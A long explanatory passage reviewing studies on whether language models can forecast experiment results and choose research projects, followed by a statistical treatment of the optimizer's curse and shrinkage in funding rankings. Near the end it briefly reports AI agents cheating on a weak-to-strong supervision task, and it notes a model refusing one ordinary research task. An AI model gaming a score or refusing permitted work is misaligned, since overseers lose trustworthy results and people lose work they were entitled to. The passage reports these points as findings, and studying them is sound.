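In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) tried to get similar results from much smaller models. They collected 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards and decided most of the winners by the result on one benchmark. Qwen3-8B, which is small enough to run on a single GPU, scored 77.1% after training, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting. Before training, it scored 20 to 25%, about what guessing independently for each order would get under the same two-order rule. The trained model was right on 71% of pairs whose scores were about one standard deviation apart and about 85% of pairs with wider gaps.

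Its skill carried over only partly to other data. On 705 pairs from fields outside language processing, with results from 2024 or later, the best trained version scored 49% and GPT-5 scored 46%. On Wen and colleagues' test data, the best version scored 67%, which is good for a small model without a search tool but ten points below the system they trained.

The version that did best on both outside tests had been trained to explain its answers, but its explanations were often poor. One reason given for preferring an idea was that it was "more recent", even though the descriptions gave no dates. Most of the trained models also favoured newer ideas on the easiest pairs. This is sensible on a leaderboard, where later methods usually score higher, but it doesn't help a funder choose between proposals that are all new.

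### Leaked answers and missing failures

A model can also score well because it has already read the results, a problem called *leakage*. To prevent this, Wen and colleagues tested only pairs in which at least one idea appeared after June 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ended, and limited the search agent to earlier papers. Mule and colleagues made sure no idea appeared in both the training and test data but did not divide their main data by date, so Qwen3 may have read some of the test papers before its special training. Its poor score before that training suggests it couldn't use anything it had read, although the training could have made that knowledge easier to use.

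The best protection is to test ideas that nobody has published. Wen and colleagues used 35 ideas from an experiment by Si and colleagues, in which researchers carried out proposals written by people and by an AI. They paired each idea with the baseline it was supposed to beat and removed the ties, leaving 33 pairs. The model correctly predicted the winner in 21 of them. Random guessing would get at least 21 right about 8% of the time, and a system with a true accuracy of 77% would get 21 or fewer right about 6% of the time, so the test is too small to show whether the model's skill carries over to unpublished ideas fully, partly or not at all. It also matters how many of the new ideas lost to their baselines. If 60% did, always choosing the baseline would have scored 60%.

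Testing on unpublished ideas also reduces the effect of publication bias, because researchers seldom write papers about methods that failed. A typical paper reports that its new method beats older ones, so anyone could do well on a test made from papers by picking the newer method. Wen and colleagues found similar accuracy whether the newer or the older idea won, so their model wasn't just picking the newer one. But almost all its training examples were methods that had worked well enough for someone to publish them or compare against them. It had little data from which to learn how those methods differ from the ideas that researchers drop after a week, which is what a funder most needs to know.

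### Forecasting the size of a change

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) avoided publication bias by running every idea themselves. They used eight small machine learning tasks from past Kaggle competitions, such as identifying dog breeds from photographs and predicting taxi fares. For each task, they started with a working program of middling quality and had GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 propose and implement changes to it. The models produced 288 ideas, 269 of which gave usable results.

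Five models then forecast the new score for each idea. Each model received the task, the existing program and its score, the idea, and the exact change to the code. Because the tasks use different measures, Bansal and colleagues divided every change in score by the standard deviation (σ) of the actual changes on that task. +1σ is an improvement as large as the typical spread of results.

They plotted the forecasts against the actual changes and fitted a straight line for each model. *R²* is the share of the variation in the forecasts that the actual changes explain, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means every point lies on the line. The slope is the average rise in the forecast for each 1σ increase in the actual change.

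| Model | R² | Slope | Right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% |

These forecasts contain real information. Only about 43% of the ideas improved the score, so always predicting "no improvement" would have been right about 57% of the time. Much of the remaining error may be unavoidable, because Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once and the result of a training run is partly luck. Many ideas also changed the score by less than 0.25σ, and the direction of such small changes may depend on how the data happened to be divided. Every model predicted the direction correctly more often when they excluded these ideas.

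But a team choosing among its own ideas should expect a lower R². To get a wide range of outcomes, Bansal and colleagues asked for half the ideas to be plausible changes that would make the score worse. Telling a good idea from one designed to fail is easier than ranking several sincere attempts. If sincere proposals had half as much predictable variance and the same unpredictable variance, Opus 5.5's R² would fall from 0.49 to 0.32.

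R² also varied a lot between tasks. Opus 5.5 reached 0.94 on classifying toxic comments but only 0.39 on dog breeds, and GPT-6 Astra ranged from 0.81 on one task to 0.02 on another. With about 34 ideas per task, a few extreme results can have a large effect on R². In a competition to predict which online requests for free pizza succeeded, one idea was to add a column with the giver's username. This raised the score by 2.75σ, presumably because the username is recorded only if somebody gave a pizza. Opus 5.5 forecast a gain of 2.96σ and Kimi K3 a loss of 0.54σ, but the actual gain came from a flaw in the data rather than a better method.

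### Why large gains are hard to spot

Opus 5.5's forecasts have a slope of 0.61, so they average about 1.2σ for an idea that will gain 2σ. Kimi K3's would average about 0.5σ. The forecasts therefore tend to make the rare idea that makes a big difference look like an ordinary good idea.

A team that runs only the ideas that Opus 5.5 predicts will gain at least 2σ would find only about one in ten of the ideas that really gain that much. Lowering the threshold to 1.2σ would let the team find half of them, but it would have to run about 8% of all ideas instead of 1%. These estimates assume that the forecasts follow a bell curve centred on zero, with the spread that the published figures imply.

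Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. This is true if one starts from the results and looks back at the forecasts, but someone choosing between ideas has only the forecasts. A second line, showing how actual changes vary with forecasts, would have a different slope, and the two slopes always multiply to R²:

0.61 × 0.80 ≈ 0.49

When Opus 5.5's forecast is 1σ higher, the actual gain is therefore only about 0.8σ higher on average. A team that scaled the models' forecasts up to correct for underestimation would make them worse. It should instead reduce Opus 5.5's forecasts by about a fifth and Kimi K3's by nearly two fifths. Even a forecaster whose numbers were right on average would have a slope below 1 on Bansal and colleagues' graph, because nobody can foresee all of a large gain. If its R² were 0.49, its slope would also be 0.49.

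### More reasoning, more context and the model's own ideas

More reasoning helped the strongest models. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, R² rose from 0.35 to 0.49 for Opus 5.5, from 0.31 to 0.41 for Fable 5.1 and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra. More reasoning made little difference for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Funders usually have to judge proposals before anyone has written the code. The three strongest models did worse when they saw only the idea without the code, although most of these differences were within the margin of error.

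Bansal and colleagues also checked whether models were too optimistic about their own ideas. They compared each model's forecasts for its own ideas with the other four models' forecasts for the same ideas, adjusting for how optimistic each model was in general. The average difference was 0.01σ, with a margin of error of about 0.07σ, so they found no sign of self-preference. This test could not detect an error that all five models share, such as overrating any idea written by a model.

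Models can mispredict which of their own ideas will work, even though they show no self-preference. When Bansal and colleagues asked for improvements, Fable 5.1's ideas raised the score 88% of the time, GPT-6 Astra's 62% and Kimi K3's 52%. Of the ideas Kimi K3 proposed for lowering the score, 27% raised it.

### Records of past experiments

Models forecast an experiment's result much better when they can read the results of similar experiments. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,653 experiments, totalling about 172,000 GPU-hours, on training and running language models. Claude Opus 5 forecast the gain from changes it had not seen. Across five research settings, the rank correlation between its forecasts and the results averaged 0.51 without any experiment records and 0.77 with records from the same setting.

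These records mattered more than the choice of model. In one setting, the weakest of 13 models had a rank correlation of 0.64 when given the records, slightly above the 0.62 that the best model achieved without them. Raising Opus 5's reasoning effort from low to maximum improved its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding the records at low effort raised it to 0.89.

Few alignment teams have hundreds of comparable experiments, but even a short log of past results may improve predictions. In a setting where a model learned to write code, 34 records raised the correlation from 0.48 to 0.62. Records from other settings also raised the average correlation across five settings from 0.63 to 0.73.

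Records of past experiments can still mislead anyone who only looks up the closest matches. In one case, a formula that averaged the results of similar experiments predicted a gain, because variants of a training method called Muon had mostly helped elsewhere. But the program being changed already used Muon, and the change made it worse by 0.036 on the study's measure. Opus 5 had forecast that it would get worse by 0.035, without seeing any records.

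### Scores and changes in scores

Language models can look much better at predicting a score than at predicting a change in the score. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) had GPT-5 predict benchmark results from written descriptions of experiments. Its predictions had a correlation of about 0.78 with the results and were off by 13.6 points on average, compared with 19.6 for experts. Accuracy was about the same for papers published before and after the model's training data ended, and for new papers that search engines had not yet indexed, so leakage probably doesn't explain the result. But many useful improvements are much smaller than 14 points, so a model could beat the experts at this task and still be unable to predict which of two training methods would work better.

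Some of this apparent skill comes from knowing the task. *MLE-World* (2026) found that statistics about a task predict many of the scores that programs will get on it. If most programs score about 90% on a task, a forecaster who knows this can predict 90% every time and usually be close, without learning anything about the ideas. A fairer comparison is with a forecaster who always repeats the last score. *TasteVal* (2026) estimates that models have closed half the gap between that baseline and the best possible forecast, and projects that they will have closed 90% of it by October 2030 if the trend continues.

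### Results from other sciences

Predicting results looks harder in the natural sciences. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) has 405 questions drawn from physics, chemistry and biology papers published after March 2025. Fifteen models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, got between 14% and 26% right, and human experts got about 20%. The models generally did best on multiple-choice questions and worst when they had to predict a number. These models are older than the ones Bansal and colleagues tested, so newer ones may do better.

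Unlike the models, the experts could tell which questions they were able to answer. They got about 5% right when they thought nobody could predict the result without running the experiment, and about 80% when they thought it was easy to predict. The models got about 20% right however predictable they rated the result. A laboratory could therefore skip some experiments on an expert's advice but not on a model's. But experts can't always tell which results they can predict. The cancer researchers who forecast replications did worse when they were more confident.

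Models did much better on an earlier test. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) introduced BrainBench, in which models and experts choose between two versions of a paper's abstract that differ only in their findings, one real and one altered. A newsletter, *LLMs surpass humans in predicting which neuroscience experiments will succeed*, gives the scores as 81% for models and 64% for experts. Wen and colleagues consider the task easy, noting that even a small model from 2023 could get above 80% after training. A model can look for the version whose findings fit the rest of the abstract, which a funder can't do because a proposed project has no findings yet.

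GPT-4 also did well in one large behavioural science experiment, on emotions, gender and social perceptions. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the measured effects, compared with 0.87 for the average forecast of 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. Bansal and colleagues cite research in which other models overestimated the size of effects in social science experiments. This may not conflict with their own finding of underestimation, since the gains in their experiments were also smaller than a reader of the forecasts would have expected.

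### From a forecast to the value of an alignment project

In most of these tests, language models predict scores that a computer can calculate soon after the experiment ends. Alignment funders often want to know whether a safety method will keep working on a new kind of model or when a model has a reason to evade it. Nobody can check forecasts about systems that don't exist yet, so researchers can't train a model on the answers the way Wen and colleagues did.

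The closest test is *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), which measures how well language models predict whether training a model on a particular dataset will cause any of 16 alignment failures. Its benchmark has over 5,000 questions about 17 models and 32 datasets, and it describes leading language models as "not naturally good" at answering them. One approach it compares is showing the forecaster what happened when weaker models were trained on the same data, which is similar to judging future systems from present ones. With only 32 datasets, though, even a good result would be weak evidence that a forecaster could predict failures from unfamiliar kinds of training.

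A correct forecast would also supply only part of the estimate of a project's value. It could replace project A's 30% chance of success with a much more accurate estimate, but it would not show whether success is worth 100 units or 10.

A project meant to provide evidence is less valuable when its result is easy to predict. The study of the monitoring method was right 80% of the time and was worth 20.8 units to the laboratory with a 40% prior. Suppose a language model could also predict, for free and with 80% accuracy, whether the method works, and its errors were independent of the study's. After reading the forecast, the laboratory would gain only 0.64 units from running the study. If the forecast was positive, the laboratory would adopt the method whatever the study's result. If the forecast was negative, a positive study would make adoption only slightly better than keeping the old method.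 A funder who favored studies whose results a model could predict confidently would therefore tend to pay for those that add the least to what the model already provides.

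## Do language models choose better experiments to run?

Laboratories usually want forecasts to help them choose which experiment to run next, a choice they can revise after every result. Three studies from October 2026 test language models on this choice, using results from real experiments.

### Reaching an expert's score with less compute

In *TasteVal*, a language model plays the researcher on eight tasks from AI development, such as choosing which text to train a language model on. The model describes an experiment in words, reads a report of the result, and then describes the next one. A fixed agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs all the code, so a model can't do better by being a better programmer. Each attempt gets 40 hours on a single GPU, with one experiment running at a time.

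For comparison, 24 experts directed the same coding agent within the same limits. Some had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and none were allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt is the expert baseline, so the baseline is harder to beat than a typical expert's result.

The *compute multiplier* measures how much less computing time a model needs than the expert to do equally well. Two attempts rarely end on the same score, so the team compares them at the lower of the two final scores. The lower-scoring attempt counts as using all 40 hours, and the other counts as using only the hours it took to first reach that score.

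compute multiplier = expert's GPU-hours / model's GPU-hours

If a model passes the expert's final score after 16 hours, its multiplier is 40/16 = 2.5. If it finishes with the score the expert had after 10 hours, its multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. A model's overall multiplier is a geometric mean, taken first over its attempts at each task and then over tasks. The multiplier doesn't count improvement beyond the expert's final score, so the team compares the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0 instead and converts the result into expert units.

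Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 and a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. At that rate, it would match the expert's final score in about 17 hours instead of 40. The interval is wide because multipliers often differ widely between tasks and there are only eight tasks, one of which Opus 5.5 refused. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra also beat the experts on average, but their intervals include 1. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's attempt, most of which was the expert's pay.

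Opus 5.5's main advantage was speed. Its final scores improved on a deliberately weak baseline by only 14% more than the best expert's did. Across leading models, the compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while final scores have doubled only about every 15 months since 2023.

If project A were a series of experiments like these, Opus 5.5 could finish it with about 870 GPU-hours instead of 2,000. A's value per 1,000 GPU-hours would then rise from 17.5 to 40, the same as project B's. But this assumes that the multiplier holds for a project that uses 50 times as much compute as a *TasteVal* task, and that project A has a score for the model to improve.

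### Taking the score away

After each scored experiment in *TasteVal*, the model sees its score on a validation set from the same source as the final test. On four tasks, the team withheld the validation set and the scoring function and told the model only that a hidden score existed. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.06. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the team did not test Opus 5.5 this way. The experts had the scoring function, so the 0.54 doesn't show that people would beat Opus 5.0 under the same conditions.

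Both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often used public data that matched its guess about the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly held out some of its training data, and scores on that data often predicted the hidden score poorly. Alignment researchers are in a similar position when they have to invent a measure of deception before they can reduce it. A model that uses compute well when given a good measure could waste most of that compute if the measure is bad.

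Even with a score, models were worse than experts at telling a real improvement from luck. In the attempts the team reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any single gain smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

The models also stuck to known methods. A language model sorted 540 final submissions into four classes: *tuned* (a known recipe with adjusted settings), *composed* (a new combination of known parts), *modified* (at least one known part with a structural change) and *invented* (at least one part that doesn't exist in the literature). It found no invented methods among these or about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. But the experts didn't invent anything either, with submissions that were 20% tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. Invention may not be a good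 strategy for forty hours of work on a fixed problem, so its absence is weak evidence of a limit specific to models.

A separate test suggests that a model can choose experiments well without forecasting their scores very well. The team had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from these runs, after showing them the earlier results from the same run. The models closed about half the gap between repeating the last score and the best possible forecast, though repeating the best score so far would close an eighth of it. If Opus 5.5 can beat experts with forecasts of roughly this quality, that is presumably because it can change its plans after each result.

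### Picking three experiments from sixteen

Wang and colleagues tested how well Claude Opus 5 chooses among existing experiments, without asking it to propose any. They had already run all 2,653 experiments, across nine settings, so they knew the gain from each. They drew random groups of 16, had the model forecast each experiment's gain, and selected the three with the highest forecasts. The loss is the gain from the best of the 16 minus the gain from the best of the three. If the best of the 16 adds 5 points of accuracy and the best of the three adds 4, the loss is 1 point.

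Records of past experiments in the same setting improved both the forecasts and these choices, cutting the loss from the choices by an average of 58% across five settings. The table gives each loss as a percentage of the loss from choosing three candidates at random. The last column shows the loss from choosing with a simple formula that uses the most similar past experiments to predict a candidate's gain.

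| Setting | Opus 5 without records | Opus 5 with records | Formula with records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a small language model | 21% | 5% | 14% |
| Training a diffusion language model | 29% | 4% | 16% |
| Distillation for mathematics | 55% | 33% | 47% |
| Reinforcement learning for coding | 53% | 20% | 51% |
| Faster inference | 84% | 59% | 38% |

Even without records, Opus 5 avoided about half of the loss from a random choice on average, and with them it avoided about three quarters. For faster inference, the formula beat Opus 5 when both had the same 457 records, so a simple formula is also worth trying for a team with a large log. In another test, records from other settings cut the average loss by 52%, although the loss rose slightly in one of the five settings.

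Some of the remaining loss is due to luck. In the mathematics setting, the records reduced the average loss from 0.48 to 0.29, but 21 runs of the unchanged recipe had a standard deviation of 0.59 points. The candidate with the best result may have won by chance, which no forecaster could have predicted.

Records of past runs improved Opus 5's forecasts much more than extra reasoning did, probably because the effect of a change depends on facts about the setting that a model can't work out by reasoning alone. For example, raising the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model being trained, helps only if the current rate is too low, and a few past runs can show whether it is.

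Reasoning may help more when the model has results to reason about. In *TasteVal*, where a model sees every earlier result from its own run, Opus 5.0's compute multiplier was 0.58 at low effort and 1.29 at maximum effort, though the intervals overlap. *TasteVal* also tested a version that made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments instead of waiting. In this version, the model often wrote down a numerical prediction before a result arrived and listed reasons for stopping an experiment early. This version was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary one at maximum effort, with an interval from 0.86 to 2.18.

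Forecasting is cheap compared with running the experiments. Opus 5 can score 16 candidates for about $6, or 5% of the computing cost of one typical experiment. Producing the records takes far more computing, about 14,000 GPU-hours for the 34 coding records at that setting's average cost. No team would run those experiments just to improve its forecasts, but a team that has already run them loses a lot by throwing away the results, including the failures.

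Wang and colleagues also simulated a longer project in one setting. In each of eight rounds, 16 new candidates arrived, Opus 5's forecasts determined which three to select, and the results of those three were added to its records. The best gain was 16% larger when the model started with 244 records from the same setting than when it started with none, and 12% larger when it started with records from other settings. These figures are averages of only five simulations, and the model was choosing among experiments that people had designed.

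### Choosing among one's own ideas

In Kanke's study, the models also had to come up with the experiments. Each of the six models read seven recent papers on language processing, once as a single agent and once as a team of agents. After each reading of a paper, it proposed five small experiments, gave each a probability of passing a set threshold, and ranked them by how worthwhile it judged them to be. Separate agents attempted all 415 experiments, so the results include the ones that a model ranked last.

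The forecasts were more accurate than giving every experiment the average pass rate from the other papers, with a Brier score of 0.192 compared with 0.240. But a fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the five plans, did about as well. The agent had also searched the literature and could read the paper's code, so either it learned little from these about the likely results or it had already put what it learned into the plans. The average forecast of all six models, each reading only the paper and the plans, scored 0.179, which suggests that a laboratory could inexpensively improve on an agent's own estimate by averaging forecasts from several models.

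Three language-model judges then ranked the five finished experiments in each set by research value. The agent's first choice was also the judges' favourite in 38% of sets, compared with 20% for a random pick. However, it beat the experiment the agent had written down first by only 3 percentage points, with an interval from −8 to 15. The two were the same experiment in 47% of sets, which makes any difference hard to detect.

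One explanation is that agents write down their best idea first, so asking for a ranking adds little. But 61% of the experiments they wrote first matched a list of obvious follow-ups to the paper, compared with 35% of those they wrote fifth. First choices also passed their thresholds more often than last choices (47% against 29%). The agents may therefore have ranked experiments partly by how likely each was to pass, which is a poor guide to how much anyone would learn from it.

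Most of the experiments stayed close to the source paper. The judges considered 194 of the 415 sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of these also went beyond the paper in a way few researchers would have thought of. An agent's first choice was no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new. Teams proposed slightly more such experiments than single agents, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the teams cost about 56% more.

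All of these verdicts come from language models, which saw the results before rating an experiment's value. In a check on one paper, the judges caught eight of ten errors that another model had planted and raised no false alarms about the originals. The two models that assessed novelty agreed much less, with one finding close earlier work for 28 of the 415 experiments and the other for 117. Kanke didn't have human researchers do the same task, so the study can't show whether people are better at ranking their own ideas.

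### Thresholds that models set for themselves

In Kanke's study, an experiment passed if its result met a threshold chosen by the model that proposed it, so the pass rate depends heavily on how strict each model's thresholds were. Suppose an experiment finds a difference of 6 points, with a 95% interval from 3 to 9. It passes if the threshold is a difference of 5 points, but fails if the whole interval has to be above 5.

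GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol used the stricter kind of test in 122 of their 140 experiments, while the other four models used it in 15 of their 275. Sound experiments passed 22% of the time with the stricter test and 45% of the time with a plain threshold. Astra and Sol therefore had low pass rates, even though the judges credited them with most of the experiments that went beyond the paper in a non-obvious way.

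In one case, four sets each included an experiment on whether a model's own prediction errors do more damage than random errors of the same size. Three of these experiments had a threshold of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had a threshold of 8 and failed. All three reviewers thought all four results supported the hypothesis.

Thresholds also affect how accurate the forecasts look. Astra had the lowest Brier score, 0.120, but only 20% of its experiments passed, so forecasting 20% every time would have scored 0.16. Fable 5.1 scored 0.222 with a 55% pass rate, and forecasting 55% every time would have scored about 0.25. Astra still beat its constant forecast by more than Fable 5.1 did, but most of the difference between their Brier scores comes from the pass rates.

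If a funder rewarded agents for meeting their own targets, it would soon receive proposals with easy targets. The funder would do better to set the target, at the point where the result would change its decision. For the laboratory considering a new monitoring method, this would be the detection rate at which the method becomes worth adopting.

### Improving a score and choosing a question

A model can beat experts in *TasteVal*, but agents in Kanke's study couldn't clearly improve on the first idea they wrote down. These results may differ because the tasks required different kinds of taste. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* distinguishes strategic taste, which is choosing a problem to work on, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to work on it. The people who designed the *TasteVal* tasks had already chosen the problem and supplied a way to measure progress. Wang and colleagues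 did the same and also supplied the possible approaches. Kanke's agents had to decide what was worth asking and what would count as an answer.

Feedback also explains part of the difference. Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments per attempt in *TasteVal*, so one bad choice usually used a small part of its budget and gave it a result to learn from. Kanke's agents committed to five experiments and a ranking before seeing any results. They might have ranked better after seeing one or two.

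This is still weak evidence that models lack strategic taste. An agent's five favourite ideas are probably close in quality, which makes them hard to rank for the same reason funded grants are. Models also agree poorly with researchers about which safety proposals are best, which also suggests they lack strategic taste, but researchers' preferences are an uncertain standard. The evidence for tactical skill is stronger because it comes from measured scores. A laboratory could reasonably let a model choose the order of experiments once people have picked a problem and a score they trust, while treating its opinion of which problem matters as one opinion among several.

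Laboratories seemed to divide the work in roughly this way in February and March 2026, the period that METR's *Frontier risk report* covers. Kanke cites the report for finding no sign that agents set research agendas, which is weaker than finding that people made all such decisions. This evidence also predates the release of all six models in Kanke's study.

Very little of the evidence concerns alignment. The *TasteVal* tasks cover training models to withstand adversarial prompts, among other areas, but the team keeps the tasks secret and doesn't report a separate result for that area. None of the settings Wang and colleagues studied involves alignment. Two of Kanke's seven source papers come close. One is about whether AI assistants for businesses can be trusted under pressure, and the other is about how training affects a model's unrelated decisions. These two papers account for about 120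 of the 415 experiments, but Kanke doesn't give separate results for them.

The findings probably apply best to alignment problems that already have a score, such as weak-to-strong supervision, although agents found ways to cheat on that problem. *TasteVal* checked every attempt and found no such cheating in the final submissions of Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, and it attributes this partly to careful prompts and task design. An alignment team would need similar precautions, and someone with time to check the results, before it could trust a model's choices as much.

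## How much does estimation error distort a ranking by value per unit of resource?

A funder who has estimated each project's value and the resources it needs can rank the projects by value per unit of resource and fund them from the top until the resource runs out. This can go wrong because the ratio is the wrong thing to rank by, or because the estimates are wrong.

### When to rank by the ratio

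With perfect estimates, funding the projects with the highest ratios first gets the most value from a budget if only one resource is scarce, no project's value depends on which others run, and every project is small compared with the budget. Any other choice could then be improved by moving resources to projects with higher ratios. For example, a laboratory that runs projects like A while turning away projects like B would gain 40 − 17.5 = 22.5 units for every 1,000 GPU-hours it moved to B.

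Ranking by value per GPU-hour can choose the wrong project when projects are large, because a project can't be run in part. Suppose a laboratory has 2,000 GPU-hours and only one project of each kind. B has the better ratio, but running it leaves 1,500 GPU-hours, too few for A, so the laboratory gets 20 units of value instead of 35. But if no project needs more than 1% of the budget, the ranking achieves at least 99% of the best possible total.

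When two resources are scarce, the rankings by value per unit of each can both be wrong. Suppose the laboratory has 4,000 GPU-hours, 12 researcher-weeks and several projects of each kind.

| Choice | GPU-hours used | Researcher-weeks used | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best value per GPU-hour first: three like B | 1,500 | 12 | 60 |
| Best value per researcher-week first: two like A | 4,000 | 6 | 70 |
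| One like A and two like B | 3,000 | 11 | 75 |

Neither ranking finds the mixture, but a laboratory with a few dozen candidates can have a computer search the combinations.

The values of overlapping projects also can't simply be added. A funder who ranked the two questions about the monitoring method separately and paid for both would overestimate their combined value by 6 units.

### The optimizer's curse

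Even if all three conditions hold and the estimates are right on average, the project with the highest estimate will tend to fall short of that estimate. A project can reach the top of a list because it is good or because someone overestimated it, so choosing the top project also selects for overestimates. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof. Let *k* be the project with the highest estimate and *m* the project that is really the best. If *t* is a project's true value and *v* its estimate, then

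*t*ₖ − *v*ₖ ≤ *t*ₘ − *v*ₘ

because *k* has at least as high an estimate as *m* and can't have a higher true value. The right-hand side averages zero, since the estimates are right on average. The left-hand side, which is the funder's surprise on learning the chosen project's true value, therefore averages zero or less. It averages zero only if the funder is certain to pick the best project.

*Optimizer's curse* quotes Smith and Winkler's simplest example, in which three options are all worth zero and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option is worth 0.85 less than its estimate on average, even though no other choice would have been better.

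The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values get further apart, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) puts the disappointment at 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart, compared with 0.22 in the original paper, and the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations, the disappointment falls to 0.07 and the chooser picks the best option 98% of the time.

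The mistake is to believe the winning estimate. The optimizer isn't making bad decisions, as the statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026). A funder who only needs to pick one of the three options loses nothing by believing the estimate, but one who uses it to decide how much to spend could lose a lot.

### How far to shrink an estimate

The right discount depends on how much of the variation between estimates comes from error. Let τ² be the variance of the projects' true values and σ² the variance of the errors. If the errors are independent of the true values, the estimates have a variance of τ² + σ² and a covariance with the true values of τ². The line that best predicts true values from estimates has a slope equal to that covariance divided by the variance of the estimates:

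*B* = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If true values and errors both follow a bell curve, a project with an estimate of *v* has an expected true value of

*M* + *B*(*v* − *M*)

where *M* is the average for comparable projects. This is the formula for shrinkage. If *B* is 0.4, a project that looks 10 units better than average is really 4 units better in expectation.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* also proves that a funder who chooses by these adjusted estimates will, on average, get the value they predict and will choose at least as well as before. But this is true only if the funder has the right values for *M*, τ² and σ².

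### Twenty projects

Research projects can differ in value by large factors, so it is easier to work with base-10 logarithms, where a difference of 1 is a factor of ten. Suppose the true value per unit of resource varies across 20 projects with a standard deviation of 0.5, so that about two thirds of them are within a factor of 3.2 of the typical project. Suppose also that the estimation errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for value and 0.3, or a factor of two, for resource use.

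These errors are not extreme. About one in ten projects in this example costs more than 2.4 times its estimate, compared with a quarter of the projects at one of Meadows and Marquis's laboratories.

The variances of the two errors add up, so

*B* = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.09) = 0.42

and the correlation between the estimates and the true values is the square root of this, 0.65.

The highest of 20 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The estimates have a standard deviation of √0.59 = 0.77, so the top project's estimate is 1.87 × 0.77 = 1.43 above the typical project's, which makes it look 27 times as good. Multiplying 1.43 by *B* gives 0.61, so the project is really 4.1 times as good. A funder with perfect knowledge would find a project 1.87 × 0.5 = 0.93 above the typical one, or 8.6 times as good.

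All these multiples are geometric means, which average the logarithms and so give less weight to a few very high values than ordinary averages would. The ranking is worth having, since a project picked at random would be only as good as the typical one, but it overstates the top project's value per unit of resource by a factor of 6.7.

| Number of candidates | How good the winner looks | How good it is | How good the best candidate is | Overstatement |
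|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 times typical | 1.9 times | 2.6 times | 2.4-fold |
| 20 | 27 times | 4.1 times | 8.6 times | 6.7-fold |
| 100 | 84 times | 6.5 times | 18 times | 13-fold |
| 1,000 | 309 times | 11 times | 42 times | 27-fold |

As the number of candidates grows, the top-ranked project gets better, but its estimate becomes even less reliable. A laboratory whose AI agents propose a thousand experiments should be much more sceptical of the top estimate than one whose staff propose three.

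To calculate *B*, a funder has to know how much projects really differ. A funder who thought the true standard deviation was 1 instead of 0.5 would shrink the top estimate too little and expect the winner to be 12 times as good as the typical project. In principle, the funder could measure the variance of the estimates and subtract the variance of the errors. But with only 20 projects, the measured variance could easily be anywhere from 0.28 to 1.02 when the true variance is 0.59. Subtracting the error variance of 0.34 then gives a *B* anywhere from 0 to 0.67.

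Organisations that run many similar experiments can correct for estimation error much better. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) reports that a shrinkage method tested at Meta reduced bias more than existing methods, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong. No alignment funder has nearly as many comparable results.

A funder can avoid overestimating the top-ranked project by getting a second, independent estimate of each project. If it ranks the projects using only the first estimates, the second estimate of the winner will be right on average, at 4.1 times the typical project. If it averaged both estimates before ranking, it would pick a better project, 5.3 times as good as the typical one, but would again overestimate it, at 16 times.

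### Dividing by an uncertain cost

If a project's staff overlook half the GPU-hours it needs, its estimated value per GPU-hour is doubled. The top of a ranking therefore contains projects with understated resource needs as well as projects with overstated benefits. In the example, the top-ranked project's estimated value is 4.1 times its true value, and the project needs 1.7 times the resources its staff estimated. Multiplying these gives the 6.7-fold overstatement of value per unit of resource.

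The same thing happens when companies bid for a contract. As a reader of Gelman's post points out, the lowest bidder has very likely underestimated the cost and so will probably lose money. Economists call this the winner's curse.

In the 20-project example, errors in the GPU-hour estimates only modestly worsen the choice of project. If the estimates were exact, the top-ranked project would be 4.6 times as good as the typical project instead of 4.1 times. The overruns may be a bigger problem, because a laboratory that fills its schedule with top-ranked projects will tend to run out of GPU-hours before the projects finish.

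Estimation error distorts the ranking more when the same optimism raises the value estimate and lowers the cost estimate. Unsuccessful industrial projects overran by more than successful ones, which gives some reason to expect this. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.5, the top-ranked project looks 40 times as good as the typical project but is only 3.5 times as good.

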